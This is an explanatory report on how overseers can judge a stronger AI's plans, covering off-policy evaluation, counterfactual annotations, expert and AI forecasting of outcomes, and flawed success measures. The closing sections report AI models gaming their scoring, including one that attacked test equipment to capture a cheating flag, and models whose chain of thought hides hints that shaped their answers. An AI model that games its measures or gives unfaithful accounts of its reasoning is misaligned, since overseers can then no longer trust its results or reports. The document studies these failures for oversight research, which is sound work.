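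The study tested this on question answering, simulated science experiments, household tasks in a text game and online shopping. The target agents were versions with further training, and the logs came mostly from earlier or more general models. Over a whole episode, the ratio between the two policies' probabilities ranged across 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, which is too wide for ordinary importance sampling to work. In one test, the doubly robust estimator gave an estimate of about 6 × 10²⁰.

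The new method put agents in roughly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.67 and 0.90. But five of the six tests compared five versions of a single agent, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. Ranking these versions from best to worst by assuming that more random actions make an agent worse would have given correlations between about 0.82 and 1.00, calculated from the published success rates. That ranking would have done at least as well as the method in four of the five tests. The sixth test combined the versions of two different agents, and the method's correlation was 0.81.

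The estimated values were much too high. In the household tasks, the best agent in one group succeeded 25% of the time, but the method estimated 79%. An agent that acted entirely at random never succeeded, but the method estimated 78%. An overseer who approved any agent with an estimated success rate above 50% would have approved them all. Checking how well the world model fitted its data would not have helped, because the study found no consistent relation between the model's fit and the accuracy of the estimates.

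Comparing responses by meaning worked better, though on an easier problem. Xiang and colleagues estimated GPT-4's win rate to within about five percentage points using human ratings of a far weaker model, Koala-13b. With ratings of the same model, they missed GPT-3.5-Turbo's true win rate of 60.7% by about one point. On a second dataset, where the true win rates were 84% and 87%, the errors were between seven and ten points. Errors of that size could easily hide the difference between one version of a model and the next.

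This is the best evidence in this area that an overseer can judge a stronger system from a weaker one's record. However, as well as the record, the method used scores from AI judges that had read the stronger model's responses. It assumes these judges make similar errors on responses with similar meanings, which may not hold when a small change in wording has large consequences. The world-model study gives the example of two observations that differ only by a negation. A program may place them close together even though they lead to very different results.

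Xiang and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they moved the target policy further and further from the logged one. At the smallest distance, their estimate missed a true value of about 4 by 0.24 on average. At the largest, it missed a value of about 11.5 by 6.2. Importance sampling did worse at that distance, estimating practically zero in all 200 runs.

### New actions and better choices

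Gottesman and colleagues conclude that "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried." They do not expect AI to use old records to discover an amazing treatment that no doctor has ever given, but they think it could work out which of the doctors' own decisions were best and help others repeat them. An AI system could be much better than any single doctor in this way without doing anything new.

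The firm can calculate how much novelty its record can tolerate. Suppose the adviser uses C for a share u of launches and chooses between A and B for the rest, with a success rate of q on those. C might fail every time, so all the record can guarantee is an overall success rate of (1 − u) × q. To show that the adviser beats the managers' 61%, this product has to be above 0.61. Ignoring sampling error, that sets a limit on u:

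| Adviser's success rate with A and B | Largest share of launches that can use C |
|---|---|
| 70% | 13% |
| 80% | 24% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 100% | 39% |

The record could not prove an adviser's worth if the adviser used C for four launches in ten, even if it never failed with A or B. The adviser might still be far better than the managers, and C might be the main reason. The record can show less of an adviser's advantage when more of it comes from doing things nobody has done. If the advantage comes from knowing which products to sell through shops and which online, the firm can see it in the 1,000 old launches and save its trials for C.

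## What an overseer's predictions add to an estimate from records

The managers may know things about C that aren't in the records of their 1,000 launches. Perhaps they have watched another firm sell that way, or they understand why customers would like it. A defender of off-policy evaluation can argue that the estimate should use this knowledge as well as the records. Statisticians have worked out how to include it if the managers can turn it into a predicted result.

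Tang and Wiens call such a prediction a *counterfactual annotation*. An expert looks at a past case and predicts what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A clinician might predict how a patient would have done on another drug. The managers might predict whether each product they sold through shops would have succeeded under C.

These predictions relax the coverage condition, because an annotated action counts as covered even if nobody took it. If the annotations are right on average, the estimate is unbiased. If the managers filled every blank in their table of launches this way, they could look up the result of the adviser's choice for each product and average these results.

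The experts can make single-step predictions without knowing what the new policy recommends. Tang and Wiens think this makes confirmation bias less likely than in an ordinary review, where experts say whether a recommendation looks sensible. In the firm, keeping the adviser's recommendation from the managers would stop the adviser from talking them into C, but it would also keep them from learning from the adviser's explanation.

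### Why a prediction cannot count as an extra record

Simply adding an annotation to the data as one more case can make the estimate wrong, even when the annotation is correct. Tang and Wiens show this with a tiny example.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of case. The first kind scores 1 and the second scores 0 whatever action a policy chooses, so every policy has a value of 1/2. The record contains one case of each kind, and the old policy chose "up" both times. An expert correctly predicts that the first case would also have scored 1 under "down". The policy we want to judge chooses "down" for the first kind and "up" for the second.

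With the annotation as a third record, "up" and "down" each appear half the time for the first kind of case:

| Record | Result | Importance weight | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind, up (real) | 1 | 0 / 0.5 = 0 | 0 |
| First kind, down (predicted) | 1 | 1 / 0.5 = 2 | 2 |
| Second kind, up (real) | 0 | 1 / 1 = 1 | 0 |

The average of the last column is 2/3, not 1/2. The first kind of case now makes up two records out of three, although it is no more common in the world than before.

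Tang and Wiens fix this by splitting the weight of one record between a case and its annotation. If each gets half, the first case contributes 0.5 × 0 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1 and the second contributes 0, so the average over the two cases is 1/2. Other splits give the same answer, provided the annotation gets some of the weight, because an annotation with a share of 1 − α has an importance weight of 1/(1 − α), and the two cancel.

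The firm could easily make this mistake, because managers will probably annotate the products they know best. In the skewed record, "always B" has a true value of 45%. Suppose the managers correctly predict the online results of the 420 familiar products they sold through shops, and add these predictions to the record as new launches. Familiar products would then make up 920 of 1,420 records instead of half, and the estimate would rise to 49%.

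### Predicting the rest of a plan

When a plan has several steps, the expert has to predict the total result from the annotated step onwards, assuming that the new policy makes all the later decisions. This is hard for an expert who cannot follow a stronger system, because they would need to know what it would do next. (An overseer who gives approval in MONA can face the same difficulty.) It is easier to predict what would happen if the usual decision makers took over again after that step.

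Tang and Wiens compared the two kinds of annotation in a simulator of sepsis treatment, using 50 sets of 1,000 simulated patients whose results ranged from −1 to 1. They also tried correcting the easier kind by estimating from the record how much it matters who makes the later decisions.

| Annotations | Typical error | Worse policies rated at least as good as current practice | Effective sample size |
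|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 34% | 77 |
| New policy continues | 0.013 | 5% | 994 |
| Current practice continues | 0.070 | 22% | 994 |
| Current practice continues, corrected | 0.028 | 4% | 994 |

Even the easier annotations were better than none. But the last three rows had the same effective sample size, even though the error in one was five times the error in another. The calculation treats an annotation like a real result, so an overseer who fills the gaps with predictions can no longer rely on the effective sample size as a warning.

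Tang and Wiens generated these predictions from the simulator rather than collecting them from clinicians, so the tests show how much good annotations would help, but not whether people can provide them. Their paper describes experiments with real annotators as the necessary next step.

### When wrong predictions are worse than none

Random errors did little harm in the simulator, because they largely cancel over many cases. An error that the experts share does not cancel.

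Suppose the managers have mostly sold through shops and underrate online selling. They predict a 50% success rate for B, when the true rate is 70%. They annotate every launch with the result of the option they didn't take, and split each record's weight equally. The estimate for "always B" then combines the 100 real online launches with 900 predictions:

0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 50% = 52%

From the record alone, the adviser's estimated success rate was 70%, nine points above the 61% for the managers' own policy. Adding the annotations lowers the estimate to 52%, nine points below the managers' rate.

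In *CANDOR*, Mandyam and colleagues try to use annotations without this danger. They start from the doubly robust estimator, where annotations can go into the outcome model, the correction, or both. They prove that biased annotations bias the estimate whenever they enter the correction. If annotations enter only the outcome model, the estimate stays unbiased, provided the logging probabilities are right and the real record has coverage.

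In the launch example, a model fitted to the 100 real online results and the 900 predictions puts B's success rate at 52%. On the real online launches, this is 18 points too low on average. The correction uses only those launches, each with a weight of 10, so it adds 18 points and returns the estimate to 70%. Including the predictions in the correction would mean checking the managers' predictions largely against themselves.

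This safer method also gains less from good predictions. Suppose the firm fits the outcome model to a second record of the same size, since the proof requires separate data for the model and the correction. By *CANDOR*'s variance formula, the standard error for "always B" would be about 4.6 points even with perfect annotations, because it comes from the 100 real results in the correction. It would rise only to about 4.9 points if the predictions were 20 points too low.

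The safer method also did better in tests on hospital records. Mandyam and colleagues used the treatment of patients without kidney disease to estimate the results of potassium dosing for patients with it. With 100 annotations from OpenAI's o1 model, the estimator that used annotations only in the outcome model had the lowest error of those tested, and the estimator from Tang and Wiens had the highest.

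An overseer with a limited budget also has to decide which predictions to collect. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether an annotation in the outcome model makes the estimate more precise depends on how biased and noisy the source is, and on how many real results there already are. Applied to the firm, the paper's formula implies that annotating all 900 shop launches helps only if the managers' average error for B is below about five points. That is close to the standard error of the 100 real results in the record used to fit the model, so the managers' predictions would have to be about as accurate as an estimate from those results.

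Xiang and colleagues also built an algorithm that chooses which cases to annotate and which source to ask. In a simulated clinic, it reduced the mean squared error by 21%, which lowers the typical error by about 11%. In a test based on school exercises, where three language models made the predictions, it reduced the mean squared error by 11%, which lowers the typical error by about 6%.

### Actions that nobody has taken

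*CANDOR*'s guarantee against biased annotations requires coverage by the real record, which is exactly what C lacks. When annotations enter the correction, the paper gives this formula for the bias, rewritten here in the notation used earlier:

Bias = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) · [1 − h(x, a) · π₀(a | x) / π₊(a | x)] · ε(x, a)

Here ε(x, a) is the average error of the annotations for action a in situation x, and h(x, a) is the average share of a record's weight that goes to the real result. π₊(a | x) is the average weight on action a, counting both real results and annotations. The square bracket is therefore the fraction of the information about an action that comes from annotations. For B in the example above, it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.9, so nine-tenths of the managers' 20-point error entered the estimate.

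If nobody has ever taken an action, the logging probability π₀ is zero, the bracket equals 1, and the whole annotation error enters the estimate. *CANDOR* does not work out this case, but it follows from the formula. Tang and Wiens prove the same result for their own estimator.

Using the annotations only in the outcome model doesn't help here either. The model's estimates for C come only from the annotations, and the record has no launches through C to correct those estimates. Xiang and colleagues confirm that the correction cannot remove the error in this case.

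Suppose the managers predict that C will succeed 80% of the time, and the truth is 50%. The table compares this with their prediction for B, assuming that the outcome model treats each way of selling separately:

| Where the annotations enter | "Always B" (predicted 50%, true 70%) | "Always C" (predicted 80%, true 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 70% | No usable estimate |
| Correction only | 52% | 80% |
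| Both parts | 52% | 80% |
| Outcome model only | 70% | 80% |

Every method that gives an estimate for C returns the managers' own prediction, 30 points too high. The firm would approve the adviser because 80% is more than 61%, and its success rate would fall to 50%. Xiang and colleagues show that without real results the bias is "never diluted", so collecting more predictions from the same people would make the wrong figure look more precise but would not reveal the mistake.

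The firm could try to measure the managers' bias and subtract it. Xiang and colleagues did something similar to choose their annotations. For each action and situation, they compared 20 real results with 20 predictions from each source. But getting 20 real results for C would require 20 trial launches, and the firm could answer the question from those without any annotations. If C's true success rate is 50%, the chance of 16 or more successes in 20 launches is less than 1%.

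Checking is much easier when an expert labels something that did happen. For *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records*, Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues (2026) worked with a charity whose staff write a note after each meeting with a homeless client. A language model classed only about 1% of the notes as recording a milestone towards housing, while the experts' figure was 4.6%. Chae and colleagues could use a limited number of expert labels to correct the model's labels across the whole record. This was possible because the experts could find the right label by reading the note, and no such note exists for C.

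The managers can still use an estimator to see how much depends on their prediction. The adviser that recommends C for 300 products and B for the other 700 has a value of 49% plus 0.3 times C's success rate, so a 30-point error about C moves the estimate by only nine points. This adviser beats the managers' 61% if C succeeds more than 40% of the time, so predicting 80% when the truth is 50% would still lead to the right decision. "Always C" beats 61% only if C succeeds more than 61% of the time, so the same error would lead to the wrong decision.

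### Language models as annotators

Because experts' time is expensive, *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) used language models to make the predictions. It used hospital records of 1,622 patients given potassium through a drip and 1,187 given concentrated salt solution. A model read a summary of the patient's condition over the previous four hours, along with advice from a medical reference work on what to look for. It then predicted what the patient's blood potassium or sodium level would have been three hours after a dose the patient had not received. A fixed formula gave this level a score of 1 if it was within the normal range, and a lower score the further it was outside that range.

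The five models were OpenAI's o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now well out of date. Mandyam and colleagues first had the models predict results for doses that patients had received, so they could check the predictions. The models scored between 0.79 and 0.89 for potassium and between 0.74 and 0.81 for sodium, on a scale from 0 to 1 for placing patients in the right range. This scale gives the most weight to the most common ranges, so it is a poor measure of accuracy at rare and dangerous levels.

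They then split the patients three ways, using one group as the record and the other group's treatment as the policy to be judged:

| Record and target | Difference in dosing | Effect of the annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Women, men | Very small | Little room to improve, and no significant gain with some models |
| Patients without and with a relevant disease | Larger | Significant gains in most cases |
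| Low doses, high doses | Very large | Error fell by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium |

The relevant disease was kidney disease for potassium and cirrhosis for sodium. The annotations helped most where the record was weakest, which is where an overseer of a stronger system would want help.

The improvement levelled off at around 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium. By then the real and predicted cases together were spread almost evenly over the possible doses, and Mandyam and colleagues suggest using this spread to decide when to stop adding annotations. An overseer could do the same, but the spread doesn't show whether the predictions are right. Combining models didn't help either. For potassium, averaging o1's and o3-mini's predictions gave a worse estimate than using o1's alone.

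These results are encouraging for gaps in the records that outside knowledge can fill. Doctors have given high doses of potassium many times, and Mandyam and colleagues chose these treatments partly because patients respond to them fairly predictably. The models could use that experience even when the record they were given lacked it. They would have much less relevant experience to use for a sales method that no firm has tried. The outcome was also a single blood test result a few hours after treatment, and Mandyam and colleagues leave more complex outcomes to future work.

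The size of the gains is also somewhat uncertain. Each target group's true value came from its own patients, who were different people from those in the record. Patients on high doses probably had lower potassium to begin with, so the measured errors may partly reflect differences between the patients. *APRIL* also left out the doubly robust correction because the researchers had to estimate both policies' probabilities, so its estimates had no protection from biased predictions, even for doses the record covered.

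### What a single number leaves out

Each model in *APRIL* also wrote a justification for its prediction. People could read the justification to check the model's reasoning, but the estimate used only the predicted number.

Suppose a manager predicts an 80% success rate for C after reading the adviser's argument that many customers live far from a shop, that C can reach them cheaply, and that they will buy without seeing the product first. A colleague can check the first claim against customers' addresses, test the second by getting a delivery quote, and ask the adviser for its evidence for the third. The colleague may also notice that C could fail even if all three claims are true, because a competitor already serves those customers. The estimator uses the 80% in the same way whether or not the managers have done any of this checking.

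A statistician could bring some of this into the estimate by asking the managers for smaller predictions. The managers might predict how many customers C would reach and what share of them would buy, then calculate sales from the two, much as *APRIL* calculated a score from a predicted blood level. They could then compare each prediction with any records that exist for it. But someone still has to choose what to predict and decide whether the conclusion follows from those predictions before anyone can use the estimator.

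Refuting an argument doesn't supply a new prediction either. If the colleague finds that the adviser misread the customers' addresses, the managers no longer have a good reason to believe the 80% figure, but they don't know what to replace it with, since C might succeed for some other reason. They may be able to defend only a range from 0% to 100%. The value of the adviser that uses C for three products in ten would then be between 49% and 79%, the same range the record gave.

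## How well do overseers foresee which plans will work?

For a plan that nobody has tried, every estimator that gives an answer returns the managers' own prediction, so the value of inspecting the plan depends on how accurate that prediction is. Suppose the adviser proposes two untried plans, the firm can afford only one, and the better plan would earn $100,000 more than the other. Choosing by coin toss would earn the firm $50,000 more on average than always picking the worse plan. Managers who pick the better plan 60% of the time would earn it $60,000 more, so reading the plans is worth $10,000, minus the cost of their time.

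To measure this kind of accuracy, researchers have to collect people's judgements of a set of plans, have someone carry the plans out, and compare the judgements with the results. This is expensive, and few studies have done it.

### Research ideas before and after execution

The most thorough attempt is *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). It builds on an earlier study of ideas for new ways to prompt language models. Human experts wrote some of the ideas, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote others. In that study, expert reviewers scored the proposals without knowing which were which.

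Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. The researchers chose their preferred topics and were randomly assigned an idea within them. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea. They had three months, spent an average of about 100 hours each, and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another group of 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Every finished project therefore has a result, whereas Jiang's comparison with later papers had no results for ideas that nobody chose to pursue.

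| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effectiveness, judged from the proposal | 4.83 | 6.00 |
| Effectiveness, judged from the results | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Change | −0.05 | −1.88 |

On the scale used for the finished projects, a 6 means a method noticeably improves on existing ones in some settings, and a 3 means it mostly just matches them. Scores for novelty, excitement and overall quality also fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas.

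The AI ideas finished about two-thirds of a point below the human ones, but this difference was not significant when each idea counted once (p = 0.27). It was significant when each of the 181 reviews counted separately, but that test is weaker because four or five reviews of one project are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general. So we can be fairly confident that the reviewers overrated the AI ideas, but not that the AI ideas were worse than the human ones.

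### An error that depends on who wrote the plan

A firm might check its managers' foresight by comparing their forecasts for their own launches with the results. If those forecasts were right on average, the firm might trust their forecasts for the adviser's launches too. In the study, the same check on human ideas would have found an error of 0.05 points, and subtracting that from the scores of the AI ideas would have left nearly all of the 1.88-point error. The reviewers' accuracy on human ideas did not carry over to AI ideas, and an estimate for untried plans includes this kind of error in full.

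Even for human ideas, the reviewers' predictions were right only on average. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas, so the scores barely helped predict which ideas would work. With so few ideas, the true correlations could be as high as about 0.5, and inconsistent scoring would also have lowered the measured ones. Among AI ideas, expected and actual excitement had a correlation of −0.32, so the proposals reviewers found most exciting tended to be less exciting in practice.

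The changes researchers made while carrying out the ideas explain little of why the AI ideas looked so good as proposals, since the AI and human ideas both had about three changes each. Six of the AI ideas had proposed recruiting people to assess the results, which helped to impress at least one reviewer, and the researchers replaced this with automatic scoring to save time and money. But the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores when Si and colleagues left those six out.

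A bigger reason seems to be that reviewers of the proposals often assumed the ideas would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Proposal reviewers rarely discussed how the experiments were designed, while reviewers of the finished projects noticed missing comparisons with other methods, unsuitable measures and high running costs. Some of the flaws could already have been found in the proposals. For instance, the researcher who carried out one AI idea found that the dataset it called for did not exist.

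The study covers one narrow field, and the judges saw only the text of the proposals. The AI was no better at research than the experts, so the study tests whether experts can spot plans that look better than they are, but not whether they can recognise good plans that look bad, like AlphaGo's 37th move. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with a newer model.

### Inspecting simulated patients

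Inspection was more successful in an earlier medical study. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt a published AI policy for treating sepsis, using the records of 20,090 intensive-care stays. The policy's developers had supported it with the kind of off-policy estimate that can also make "never treat" look like a good policy. The policy came with a model of how patients respond to treatment, so Ji and colleagues could use it to predict a patient's course under the policy and compare the prediction with the patient's medical notes.

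Ji and colleagues used two rules to choose which cases to inspect. The first selected conditions in which the policy recommended far more aggressive treatment than doctors usually gave, and in which doctors had chosen that treatment at most 1% of the time. The second selected patients whose simulated results were much better than their real ones. The researchers suspected that both kinds of surprise would often come from mistakes in the model. However, a rule that selects rare actions would also have selected AlphaGo's 37th move, which was a discovery, so someone still has to judge which surprises are mistakes.

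The first patient they describe was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had greatly reduced or stopped her fluids and vasopressors, but the policy would have restarted both at larger doses, which could have caused fluid to build up in her lungs. In two of the five simulations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors. Doctors would normally wean a patient off these drugs and then monitor her before letting her leave.

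The second patient had died of respiratory failure, with pneumonia and advanced lung cancer. He survived in all five simulations, although the policy gave him only limited fluids and vasopressors, which do not treat cancer. The clinical notes mentioned the cancer, but the model's description of the patient left it out.

Two patients chosen for being extreme can't show that a policy is bad. But they gave Ji and colleagues specific questions to check against the full dataset:

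| What looked wrong | What the full dataset showed |
|---|---|
| Simulated stays ended too soon | The data treated stays longer than 20 four-hour steps as ending at step 20, which led the model to overestimate the chance of leaving earlier |
| The policy favoured unusually high vasopressor doses | In the 100 conditions where doctors chose the policy's action least often, it had about 6 cases per condition behind it, compared with about 155 for the most common treatment |
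| Patients left while still on vasopressors | This happened in 5% of the real stays that ended in discharge and survival, and in 53% of the simulated ones |

The policy recommended the aggressive treatment for the first patient based on only six earlier patients who had received it, all of whom survived. Of the 161 patients in the same condition who got the usual treatment, 148 survived, or 92%. If the aggressive treatment also had a 92% survival rate, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time, so the six cases were hardly evidence that it was better.

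Ji and colleagues recommended handling long stays differently in the data, accounting for small samples, and considering more information about patients' underlying illnesses. They did not retrain the policy, so we don't know how much these changes would have improved it. They also didn't test how often a clinician would find fault with a good policy.

### Finding faults and making estimates

In the clinical review, doctors could check specific predictions, such as a patient leaving intensive care within hours, against the notes and ordinary practice. They did not have to estimate how many lives the policy would save. The reviewers of research ideas, however, had to score ideas that had no results yet. So people inspecting a plan may be better at finding out why an estimate is wrong than at producing a good estimate unaided. The two studies differ in so many ways that they only suggest this,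 but newer work provides some tests of it.

People seem to be poor at predicting unaided which plans will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), 25 experts on language models predicted which of two published research ideas had performed better. Five experts judged each pair, and the majority was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), which is about chance. Accuracy was only 60% even when Wen and colleagues used just the expert who turned out to be best on each topic.

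Experts in the natural sciences did badly too, but they could tell which of their answers were more likely to be right. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts answered about 20% correctly. They also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The 15 AI models tested scored between 14% and 26%, and their accuracy stayed around 20% however predictable they rated a result.

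An overseer who knew as well as the experts did when their own predictions were reliable could rely on foresight for the predictable plans and require trials for the rest. Foresight would then be enough in only a minority of cases. If accuracy was 80% on the most predictable questions, at least 5% on all the others and 20% overall, the most predictable questions made up at most a fifth of the total. The experiments also came from published human research. Nobody has shown that experts know when to trust their judgement of an AI's plan, and the reviewers of the AI research ideas made a mistake that judging human ideas would not have revealed.

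The other half of the idea, that people are good at finding faults, needs qualifying. In October 2026 the company Molecule.one and Google used AI to plan 384 chemistry experiments, and chemists checked and adjusted the plan. The first run mostly failed because two starting materials used in most of the experiments were incompatible. According to *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"* (InternetUA, 2026), neither the people nor the AI had noticed this during planning. One experiment without one of these materials worked. The team replaced that material, changed the conditions, and got the compound they wanted in 37 of 96 further attempts.

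A polished text can make faults harder to find. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, compared rewritten versions of 26 research ideas with the originals, which their authors had carried out. A judge given only the unlabeled texts preferred the rewrite in ten of the 26 pairs. Giving the judge a way to look up information did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better, but nobody had tested them, so the judge had no results to support the preference.

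The sepsis review may have succeeded mainly because the model had made detailed predictions about real patients and there were notes to compare them with. The chemists had only a plan until the first run failed. If this is right, the firm's managers should ask the adviser for more than a recommendation of C and a sales forecast. They could ask how many orders it expects in the first week, what delivery will cost and how many customers will return the product. They may know enough about some of these to spot an impossible figure, even if they couldn't forecast sales themselves.

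### Whether AI models can supply the foresight

An overseer could also ask another AI model to predict the result. The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* reports that models scored 81.4% on a test where 171 neuroscientists scored 63.4%. They had to tell the real summary of a study from a copy with altered results. Wen and colleagues consider this much easier than predicting which of two separately written ideas will work.

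On Wen and colleagues' own harder task, ordinary models in 2025 scored around 50%. This may understate the models' ability, because the researchers counted an answer as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the two ideas. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored 25%.

Training on past results helped a great deal. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The model then got 77% right on the full test. On the 45 pairs that the experts also judged, it got 29 right and they got 22. It was also right on 21 of 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, about half of them written by AI, though random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026)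 likewise found that small models trained on past results could beat much larger ones without that training.

These trained forecasters are outcome models because they learned from a record of earlier ideas and their outcomes. They don't give an overseer the kind of reasoning that Ought wanted people to check. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy was only 48%.

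More recent general-purpose models can make useful predictions without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three AI models propose 288 changes to programs for small machine-learning tasks. They asked for half of the changes to improve the score and half to make it worse. Five models then predicted each result from the code and a description of the change.

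| Model | Predicted the right direction | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 |

Always predicting a worse score would have been right a little under 60% of the time, judging from how often the changes helped. The models showed no sign of favouring their own ideas.

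Bansal and colleagues stress that every model underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. But an overseer sees the prediction first and has to estimate the result from it, which requires the slope of results against predictions. Multiplying this slope by the slope of predictions against results gives R², so for Opus 5.5 it is 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.8. If Opus 5.5 predicts that one change will beat another by one standard deviation, the real difference will average about 0.8 standard deviations. For the five models, the slope of results against predictions ranges from about 0.6 to 0.8, so an overseer should expect less than the predicted gain.

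*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 American survey experiments about as accurately as pooled human forecasts but overestimated the size of the effects.

It is unclear whether the gap between expected and actual results has narrowed. AI models are probably better forecasters than they were in 2025, but the tasks in these studies are too different for a direct comparison. In the tests by Bansal and colleagues, each experiment ran for at most 15 minutes, and the models could see the exact code. No people made predictions, and every idea came from an AI, so the results don't show whether human reviewers still overrate AI plans, or whether AI forecasters make larger errors on AI plans than on human ones.

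Longer reasoning and seeing the code each tended to help the three strongest forecasters, but the two weakest gained little from either. This suggests that an overseer weaker than the system it oversees may not foresee outcomes well even when given more time and detail.

Small trials can make up for some of the errors in foresight. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* that models given a checked analysis of the data picked the better of two machine-learning solutions 61.5% of the time. Their agent makes such predictions first, then checks them by running code, and it reached good solutions six times faster.

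Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, measured how much the trials themselves add. Their research agent proposed 15 changes at each step and could fully run only one. They compared several ways of choosing it, over 20 tasks with 24 hours for each:

| How the agent chose | Average score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 0% |
| A model read the proposals and earlier results | 0.711 | 42% |
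| A model also ran small pilot experiments | 0.729 | 70% |
| Running all 15 and keeping the best on validation data | 0.748 | 100% |

The pilots used some of the 24 hours, so the agent that ran them at first fell behind the one that only read. The extra runs in the last row did not use any of that time, so that row serves only as an upper bound. Foster and colleagues asked their model to rank the proposals because they had found language models unreliable at forecasting exact results. A ranking is enough for choosing what to try next, but an overseer deciding whether even the best plan is good enough to approve still needs an estimate of its result.

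## Can outcomes, stated reasons and behaviour be taken at face value?

Suppose the firm tries C on 50 products and 35 succeed. The adviser has explained clearly why it chose C, and it did nothing alarming during the trial. The managers are still assuming that their sales figures measure what the firm wants, that the explanation gives the adviser's real reasons, and that the adviser will behave after approval as it did before.

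### Results that measure the wrong thing

Off-policy evaluation estimates the average of whatever the firm recorded. Let r(x, a) be the average recorded result, as before, and let u(x, a) be the average of the result the firm actually wants. Even a perfect estimate of a policy's value is then wrong by

Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) · [r(x, a) − u(x, a)]

The size of this error depends on the policy. Suppose the firm counts a launch as a success if it sells well for three months, and deep early discounts raise that success rate by 40 points without doing the firm any lasting good. The managers discounted one launch in 20, so their success rate was only two points too high. If an adviser discounted four launches in five, its success rate would be 32 points too high. A measure can therefore work well for years and then fail when a new system starts choosing the actions. Farquhar and colleagues expect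 such failures to become more likely as training methods improve, because the policies that score highest on an inexact measure tend not to do quite what people wanted.

A trial has the same weakness. The managers could see how the adviser's launches score after three months instead of guessing, but they would still be using the wrong score.

The rules of Go settle who has won, as do the rules of chess, so AlphaGo's 37th move did not have this problem. Farquhar and colleagues note that winning is also fairly well defined in the video game StarCraft, but people may take for granted a limit on how many actions a player makes per minute. Success is much harder to define in a conversation or in general computer work. There, a baffling strategy with a high score may be a real discovery, or it may be a bad plan that led to unfamiliar conditions where the measure no longer works.

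Repeating the trial doesn't help to distinguish good plans from plans that exploit the measure. Suppose the adviser has produced 40 baffling plans that score well, of which 10 are good and the other 30 exploit the measure. A plan picked at random from the 40 has a 25% chance of being good. If the firm tries it on another 50 products and it scores well again, the chance is still 25%, because both kinds of plan would score well again. To learn more, the firm needs a different measure, such as how many customers come back within a year.

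AI models do exploit flaws in how their tasks are scored. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models did this slightly more often when they reasoned for longer, though the size of the effect varied a lot between models. But newer models don't always cheat more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models try to capture a hidden "flag" by solving very hard computer-security problems. OpenAI put a second flag in the equipment around the problem, where taking it would be cheating. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that equipment in 55.4% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the real problem 1.3% of the time. Someone who counted only captured flags could have mistaken the cheating for skill.

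### Reasons that leave out what mattered

An overseer who reads the adviser's reasons might notice that its plan depends on discounts, but only if the reasons mention them. Modern language models usually write a *chain of thought* before they answer, and researchers call it faithful if it reveals what influenced the answer.

The usual test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user favours a particular option. If the model's answer changes to match the hint, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models rewarded in training for using hints used them more but mentioned them under 2% of the time.

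Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for the least faithful model and 89.9% for the most faithful. The results also depend on how the reasoning is classified, since three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

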